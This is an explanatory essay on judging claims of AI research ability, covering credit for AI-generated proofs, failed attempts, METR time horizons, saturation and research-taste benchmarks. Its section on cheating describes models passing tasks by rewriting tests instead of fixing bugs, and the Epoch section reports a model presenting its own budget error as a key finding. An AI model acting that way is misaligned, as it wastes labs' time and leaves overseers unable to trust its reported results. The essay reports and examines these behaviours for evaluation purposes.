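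The two of them had used OpenAI's tools in their work, and Buckmaster asked whether that work had reached OpenAI's model. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It also wrote that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Lean can't show where the idea came from, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) observes that the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

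By OpenAI's own account, the model had help from people. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which gave its staff reason to think such a problem was within reach. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. When agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also had a coding agent collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on. None of this help was a mathematical idea, as far as that account goes, but people did much of the work of deciding where to put effort, which is a large part of research.

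People can describe the same discovery differently without disagreeing about it. Tao wrote that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used an internal AI model to generate the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, while Aaronson called it Anthropic's proof.

The best evidence is a full record of the prompts and replies, which lets an evaluator find where the key idea first appeared. If it was in the user's prompt, the model developed an idea it was given. If the model suggested it alongside thirty others, the user still had to judge which one was worth pursuing.

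### How many attempts failed

Suppose one model solves one problem in five and another solves one in 5,000. The first company tries five problems, and the second tries 5,000. Each then announces a solution to a hard open problem, and the announcements look the same. The chance of at least one success in n attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which comes to 67% for the first company and 63% for the second. So the two are about equally likely to have something to announce. The other numbers are very different. The table assumes that each attempt costs $2,000 and that an expert needs an hour to check it.

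| | One success in 5 | One success in 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving the next similar problem | 20% | 0.02% |
| Computing cost of one success | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Checking time for one success | 5 hours | 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years |

A computer can check proofs written in Lean, so a company with a large budget may tolerate a low success rate. In a field without such a check, the last row shows that the second model would be almost useless.

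The $2,000 figure comes from the August announcement. Willison (2026) takes it to mean that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results, while Howlett gives it as the total for all ten. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent money on but failed to solve.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 372 results, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Counting all 372 as successes gives a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, write that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Only 42% of the 372 had a complete Lean proof, or about 4% of the problems tried. Within days OpenAI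 had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Even 4% is extraordinary for major open problems. Leech and colleagues also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without knowing how OpenAI chose each set of problems, nobody can tell whether the rate is lower only because the problems were harder.

Counting the failed attempts also raises the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total per published result was about $1,100 to $11,000. The September effort was much more expensive. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.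 Quanta reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated the cost at several million dollars.

In AI research, failed attempts also make it more likely that a reported experimental success is false, whereas a machine-checked proof stays correct however many attempts came before it. Suppose accuracy varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and a model tries 40 changes that have no effect. On average, the best of the 40 will score about 2.2 points above the usual result, and it will look like a discovery if the user hears only about that one.

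An evaluator should ask for every run, including those that crashed or that the user abandoned. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by Dhruv Trehan, sets a good example.

"Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet" reports four attempts to have AI carry out a research project on its own, one of which led to an accepted paper. That paper, on detecting when users try to get round a chatbot's safety training, appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI authorship. Someone who saw only the accepted paper would know that the system could produce one, but not that it took four attempts.

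### Whether the success repeats

A user can repeat a success by running the model again on the same problem, which shows how much luck was involved, or by giving it new problems of the same kind, which shows how far the ability extends. Repeating the same problem is enough when the success is the best-scoring of 40 useless changes. If the user reruns that change several times, its average gain should shrink to about zero.

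Sometimes a result is repeated by accident. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Later that day OpenAI released its own proof. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar on a first reading. Because two companies' systems solved the same problem, the success was probably not a fluke of one system, but we still don't know how often either system succeeds.

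To measure a success rate, someone must choose the problems before anyone knows which ones the model will solve. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, did this with ten problems from the research of leading mathematicians, who had solved them but not published the solutions, so a model could not look them up. OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs had a week to try the problems with AI (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

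OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems, and eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that it solved five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them, and that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review. Because the list of problems was fixed, readers can see the five failures as well as the five successes.

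Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they are a fair sample of similar problems, five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The score also doesn't show what the model could do unaided. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the work a "chaotic sprint" and admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". A stricter test would fix the number of attempts and the human help allowed, as well as the problems.

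Howlett concluded from the results that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The February score is therefore useful mainly as a record of that month's models, though the design is still good.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar idea to the Erdős problems with a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. When it announced the benchmark, Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. A correct answer to an unsolved problem is a discovery, whereas the people who set First Proof's problems already had the answers. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the problem may be too hard for anyone to solve. The list also depends on Bloom's knowledge of the literature, which proved incomplete in October 2025.

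A small AI lab could test a model on ten questions that its researchers have answered by experiment but not published, giving the model the same data and computing budget that they had. It would decide beforehand how many attempts to allow and what counts as a correct answer, and ask someone who doesn't know which answers came from the model to mark them. The lab should also record how long the marking takes. If the model gets one question right and each wrong answer takes a day to expose, a researcher will spend nine days checking wrong answers to get one correct one.

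## Reading a benchmark score for research work

A lab with no time to build its own test will usually start from a published benchmark score. That score can change with the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions, the tools and number of attempts the model is allowed, and the rule for marking each attempt. METR's time horizon is a good example to study in detail because METR explains its choices and outsiders have reanalysed its data.

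### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure so that people could compare AI systems with human abilities. METR gets the number in five steps:

1. Collect tasks. The January 2026 version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, and harder ones include training a classifier. Each has full instructions and a program that marks the result.
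2. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks there is no valid timing, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so METR uses an expert's estimate.
3. Run the model six times on each task.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
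5. Find the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

Take an invented model with α = 1.8 and β = 0.6, and measure t in hours. Its time horizon is eight hours, and the rest of the curve looks like this:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |

For an 80% chance of success, the task has to take a person about 1.6 hours. For 99%, the formula gives less than three minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring those would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

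METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work by itself. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range close to its horizon. It never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

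The people METR timed were also new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who has maintained the same code for five years, like the developers in METR's 2025 trial, might do a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

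### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on new, longer tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold per year.

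The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Their results were weaker where feedback was slow or unclear. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other kinds of work might not have seen the same speedup.

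The update also included the two tests of judgement described earlier, in which models designed evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America says METR's staff found "not one" of the designs useful, but it took that claim from MIT Technology Review, and its article also misstates the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months instead of seven. Kinniment and colleagues' overall finding that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too sounds more encouraging. Both can be true, because the designs could be getting better without yet being good enough to use.

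A report that "not one" design was useful is stronger evidence when there were more designs. If none of ten is useful, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, while none of a hundred would put it below about 3%. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often people's designs would pass. Researchers discard many of their own ideas for evaluations, so a fair comparison would mix designs by people and models and hide which were which.

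### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, explains the benchmark's design and describes an earlier round. The tasks are regular parts of the job at Epoch, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and the model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Graders check the work against a rubric listing what they would expect from a human colleague. The score is the share of the rubric that the model satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In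 October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation. If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back every time. The models may also have earned most of their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

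A benchmark score can be a poor measure of the damage an error does. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. This mistake might lose only a few points on a rubric, but a lab that believed the finding would be wrong about the models' abilities.

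Epoch's standard partly reflects its house style. Fable 5.1 lost points for a cluttered chart, which another organisation might have accepted. Epoch had also removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but hides some progress. If five tasks average 65% and a sixth scores 100%, dropping the sixth lowers the average from 71% to 65%.

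The index ranks models against each other, so even the best model can fail the employee standard. Someone choosing between models needs the ranking, but they also need to know whether a model meets the standard before deciding to stop checking its work.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

A METR study shows what benchmarks can miss when they use only tidy tasks. METR tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It found that the agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it was, because of poor formatting, thin testing or low general quality. Missing information was probably not the reason, since METR's researchers reviewed every task by hand and believed that none required private knowledge (*Research Update*, 2025). The sample was small and the agents are now old, but the same problem could affect any benchmark that checks only whether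 code runs correctly.

Company records suggest that the gap persists. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so the task length at which they would succeed half the time is very roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure. Naam's comparison implies that the longest tasks agents could do with 80% reliability took about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These figures are rough, partly because staff don't give agents a random sample of their work.

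METR's tasks are tidy partly to make the comparison between models and people fair, since both get the same instructions and neither knows the project. If a lab can describe a job completely and write a program that grades the result, METR's horizon is a reasonable guide to whether a model can do that job, but not to whether it can decide which job is worth doing.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Even a much better model could score only slightly higher on either.

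Saturation makes time-horizon estimates less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The January version of the task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that getting a few of the longest tasks right, by luck or by overfitting, can raise a model's estimated horizon a lot.

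A model can exceed what one test is able to measure and still have obvious weaknesses on another. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

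A saturated score still sets a lower limit on what a model can do. Finding the upper limit takes harder tasks, which are expensive because someone has to time people doing them. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. People who are used to working with AI may also have become slower without it, which would make the tasks look longer than they are.

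METR therefore also uses other evidence. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project with a written report. This gives a fuller picture but makes METR more dependent on the developer.

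### Cheating on the scoring rule

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by rewriting the test that detects a bug instead of fixing the bug. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks and passes another 30 without solving them. Its score is 70%, the same as that of a model that solved 70 tasks.

An evaluator should ask how a benchmark deals with cheating. METR, for example, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious behaviour in its runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it also changed or removed some that were easy to cheat on.

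For research, the cheating rate matters in its own right. A lab that asks a model to lower a training error wants a better method. If the model finds a way to report a lower error without improving the method, it wastes the lab's time, even if someone catches the cheating.

### Best and typical performance

Benchmarks tend to use hard questions, so they show the most difficult things a model can do but are weaker evidence of how often it fails at easy ones. GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet in Epoch's pilot experiment it made the basic mistake of setting the token budget too low.

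Small failure rates also add up over many tasks, which a benchmark that reports only single tries doesn't show. Suppose a model gets an easy kind of task right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It has only about an 86% chance of getting five in a row right (0.97⁵), and it will make about six mistakes in a run of 200.

A model can have a high score on a hard test and a mediocre one for consistency, and both can be accurate. Which score matters more depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A researcher who wants one good idea and can easily recognise it can ignore the failures. But if she wants the model to run 200 experiments overnight and summarise them, she needs it to get the easy parts right every time.

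### Charts chosen by developers

When a company launches a model, it chooses which benchmarks to show and how to run them. OpenAI's launch page called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent model in the world. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Astra's score on Epoch's index. Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A lab that wanted help with code and relied on the overall ranking would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. The order also depends on the test, since Astra came out slightly ahead on Terminal Bench 4.0, which involves long jobs at a computer's command line.

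Unequal test conditions can also bias a comparison between models. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, OpenAI's chart for ARC-AGI-3 compared Astra's 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio doesn't consider the adapter unfair in itself, since real products often work that way. But the gap between Astra's score and an older model's then reflects both the better model and the adapter, and a reader can't separate the two effects.

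The software around a model can affect its score even when the tester has nothing to sell. METR moved its tests from one software system to another in January 2026 and reran five models on the same tasks. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system, and o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the new one. In a fair comparison, testers give every model the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget, or they give each model the setup that suits it best and describe that setup.

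### How much better is better?

A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but even an accurate chart of the scores can't easily show how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this would take an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, so a small rise in a benchmark score might reflect a large improvement in ability, or the reverse.

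The practical effect of a ten-point rise in a model's success rate at reproducing published experiments depends on the starting rate. A rise from 10% to 20% halves the average number of attempts per success, from ten to five, which matters most if attempts are expensive. A rise from 80% to 90% barely changes the number of attempts but halves the number of failures someone has to catch.

Time horizons also have this problem for short tasks, even though an hour is a natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, they found a relationship between task length and difficulty close to the straight line that METR assumes, so equal multiples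 are easier to compare among recent models, which have horizons of hours.

An evaluator doesn't need an interval scale for most decisions. The head of a lab needs to know whether a new model now succeeds often enough at a particular job to be worth the effort of checking its work, not whether it is twice as capable as the old one.

### What benchmarks do better than user reports

One big advantage of benchmarks over personal experience is that every model is given the same tasks. Someone who says a new model is much better than the last one is comparing its results on this week's problems with a memory of the old model's results on last year's. A benchmark also counts failures, which users seldom write about, and an evaluator can look up which tasks a model failed and read what it did.

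Comparisons over time can be accurate even when the scores themselves have large errors. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

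METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this is untested. If it did, it would have underestimated how long tasks take a typical expert, especially the hardest tasks, which could change the trend.

Changing the tasks can also invalidate the comparison. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. So it would be a mistake to credit better models with the whole difference between November's 27 hours and a figure from an older set of tasks.

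### A short procedure for reading a score

1. Read a few of the tasks and find out how they are marked. If they don't resemble the work you have in mind, a better score won't help. A lab that wants a model to choose its weekend experiments will learn more from tests of research judgement, such as TASTE and TasteVal (the subject of the next section), than from a time horizon.
2. Look for the success rate on tasks about as long as yours, at the reliability you need. A 27-hour horizon means a coin flip on a 27-hour task.
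3. Count the tasks at that level of difficulty and check the confidence interval. If the best models solve nearly everything, treat the score as a minimum.
4. Find out what the testers did about cheating, and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.
5. Compare models only on the same version of the benchmark and under the same conditions, preferably as run by someone who doesn't sell either model.
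6. Give the model five or ten jobs that your own staff have already finished, and mark its work as you would mark theirs. Note how long the corrections take. If fixing the model's work takes a researcher six hours and doing the job herself takes five, the model isn't ready for that job, whatever it scored elsewhere.

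## Testing whether a model can tell good research ideas from bad ones

A lab that wants a model to choose its experiments or research directions needs evidence about the model's research judgement, or taste. Testing this is hard because there is no obvious answer key. A project may take months to produce a result, and even then a good idea can fail because of a mistake in carrying it out, or a weak one can succeed by luck. Experts can give an opinion within minutes, but they often disagree.

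Researchers have therefore tried several kinds of ground truth, including experts' preferences, reviewers' scores, later papers and citations, and the results of experiments. Models look strongest when they can run an experiment, see the result and choose again, and weakest when they have to predict what experts will think of an untested proposal.

### Experts' preferences

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced safety researchers. Much of this research concerns the risks of future AI systems, so an experiment often can't settle which proposal is better. They built the benchmark in four steps:

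1. They collected 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to them, and the team edited this list down to 45 questions. The model then wrote three new proposals for each.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, at first alone.
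3. The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, after which everyone could revise their scores and say how confident they were.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

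A model sees both proposals and has to pick the one that the confident researcher preferred.

The researchers' first impressions were nearly useless as an answer key. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimated it at 77% for the final 92 pairs. They had to estimate because they often compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single researcher from the other discussion had scored both proposals.

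Recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagree. Misreading a proposal accounted for 17% of the disagreements and not knowing about earlier work for 9%, and a conversation can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Disagreements of these last two kinds can remain even when both people have read the proposal carefully.

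Noisy labels also limit how well even a perfect judge could do. Suppose that the label and the other researchers' judgement are each right with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A judge who always knew the better proposal would match the labels only about 87% of the time.

### Is 60% better than guessing?

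The best of the 19 models tested was Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 60% at its highest effort setting. A model that guesses on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or about five percentage points. Fable 5's score is therefore just under two standard errors above 50%. It is also the highest of 19 scores, and the best of 19 independent guessers would get about 60% on average. The real uncertainty is larger still, because many of the pairs share a proposal.

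Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort, and rose by the same amount when it had to score one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69%, more than three standard errors above chance.

It did much worse on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models seem to have favoured the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but people in labs often describe a problem, collect several proposed solutions and ask a model to rank them. It would be worth asking again without the description of the problem, and also with the proposals in a different order, since changing the order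 alone shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about 17 points, which is easier to distinguish from noise than Fable 5's lead over chance. But the comparison slightly favors the researchers, because unlike the models they had someone to discuss the proposals with. The 77% also applies only to pairs the team kept because one proposal had seemed clearly better to someone.

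The researchers and the models also had little time. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote no more than several thousand tokens per decision on average. A researcher about to commit four months to a project would probably read the related papers and ask a few colleagues. TASTE is therefore evidence about quick judgements of short documents, and either group might do better with a week.

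Newer models have not clearly improved on Fable 5's score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the benchmark in November. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, since guessing on 92 pairs will often produce 45%, but a much lower score would mean that the model's choices consistently favor something researchers dislike.

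GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that Khanna, Putterman and Song credited with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as highly intelligent but short on wisdom, and reports that it has trouble working out what the user wanted. These accounts are compatible because a model working on mathematics can try many ideas and check which of them lead to a proof, whereas in TASTE it has to guess what experienced people would value and can't check anything.

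### Reviewers' scores

Scientific conferences produce many expert judgements, so a benchmark that uses them can be much larger. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers there give each paper a separate score for soundness. The team kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed, and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's research plan, without the results. The final set has 641 plans with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

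In SoundnessBench, a plan is sound if its experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The benchmark tests whether a model can spot flaws such as a missing comparison or the wrong measure of success. A sound plan may still be dull or unimportant, so SoundnessBench covers a narrower judgement than TASTE does.

On average, the 12 models tested approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any plan that was not clearly strong. Approval fell to 20% for unsound plans, but also to 36% for sound ones.

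The strict instructions made models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The average of the share of sound plans approved and the share of unsound plans rejected was 59% with ordinary instructions and 58% with strict ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

To see how reliable such an approval is, suppose a lab has 100 proposals, 20 of them sound, and a model performs as it did on the benchmark.

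| Model and instructions | Sound proposals approved, of 20 | Unsound proposals approved, of 80 | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average model, ordinary | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 13 | 22 | 37% |

Overall, 20% of the proposals are sound, compared with 24% of those approved by an average model with ordinary instructions, so such approval should hardly change anyone's mind. Approval from better models is more informative, but the right instructions depend on the model. Strict wording improved Claude Opus 4.6's judgement but led GPT-5.4 to reject every plan. A lab can check how its own model behaves by including a few old proposals with known flaws among those it reviews.

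The main weakness of SoundnessBench is that the reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so they may have marked it down for a problem that nobody could have seen in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. Models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each plan, and the first round of TASTE shows that two experts may agree very little. The models in the study were also older than Fable 5, so the exact rates are out of date.

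### Models as reviewers of other models

An earlier section suggested that someone excited about a chatbot's idea should show it to a different model. But the second model's praise may be weak evidence that the idea is good, because models may rate text written by other models too highly.

In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had one human researcher and three AI assistants write a one-page plan for each of eight real research projects. Four physicists and two newer models then scored the 32 plans without being told who had written them. The physicists gave human and AI plans almost identical averages, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Both models scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones.

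This could be a bias towards text that sounds like a model, or the models may have followed the scoring guide more literally. The guide rewarded clear structure, precise lists of tools and explicit discussion of risks, which AI plans tend to include. The study is small, with eight human plans, and the physicists often disagreed. Either way, a high score from a model could reflect a tidy write-up more than a good idea, which is another reason to ask the model for flaws instead of a score.

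This bias wouldn't explain the poor results on TASTE, where a model wrote every proposal.

### Later papers and citations

Instead of asking experts, researchers can look at what the field did next. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite as earlier work on measuring research taste, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly other papers cited them. All 38 were on ways of improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. Models were given summaries of two papers, without results, and chose which project to recommend. The leading models of late 2025 were all about equally bad at picking the paper that was cited faster.

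Citations are easy to count but only loosely related to the quality of an idea. A paper from a famous lab gets more attention than it would from an unknown one, and a convenient method can collect citations faster than an important finding. The summaries also left out many technical details that might have affected a paper's success. A model could therefore score poorly on TastyBench and still have decent judgement.

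In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models' own research ideas. They gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches.

That result fits a common complaint that AI-generated ideas are on sensible topics but too vague to be useful. The benchmark, though, rewards ideas for resembling what people did. Researchers follow fashions, and an excellent idea that nobody else had in 2026 would count as a miss. Resemblance is a reasonable standard for a lab that wants a model to keep up with its field, but a poor one for a lab that wants ideas its competitors haven't had.

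### Which idea wins the experiment

Experimental results are a more objective ground truth. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safety training. The task was to predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. The test pairs were all published after the training cutoff of the model they built on.

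Human experts were right on 48.9% of the pairs from natural language processing, about the same as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and combined with a system for looking up papers was right on 64.4% of those pairs and 77% of the full test set. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, which did not have this training, did no better than chance, even when it could look up papers.

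The experts' result is a problem for benchmarks like TASTE, because if experts can't predict which method will win, a model that perfectly imitates their preferences may not be able to either. Disagreement with experts is therefore not proof of bad judgement, though their preferences can still be informative about things that a benchmark result leaves out, such as whether the question matters.

The study also shows that a model's judgement depends on its training. A weaker general model became quite skilled at this task after training on thousands of past results, while o3 showed no skill at it despite its greater general ability. A lab with good records of its own experiments has the data to train a model in a similar way.

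The main weakness is that conference papers are a selected sample. People publish methods that worked on tests they chose, and most failures never appear. When the team tried its system on unpublished ideas, accuracy was 63.6%, which is better than guessing but lower than the 77% on published work. The results also come from 2025 models, which are too old to show how well an ordinary model would do now.

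### Efficient choice of experiments

Predicting a winner involves a single choice, but most research is a cycle of running an experiment, looking at the result and choosing what to try next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on this cycle with eight open-ended tasks that resemble work at leading AI companies.

The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't gain an advantage by writing better code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

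The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match a human expert. If the expert reaches a result after 23 hours of computing and the model reaches it after ten, the model is 2.3 times as efficient. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

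This is strong evidence that the best models can choose experiments well when someone gives them a problem and a measure of success. The size of their advantage is much less certain. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency. The baseline also depends on who took part. A typical researcher would find it hard to match the best of two or three experts, but a lab's own specialist on a problem might do better.

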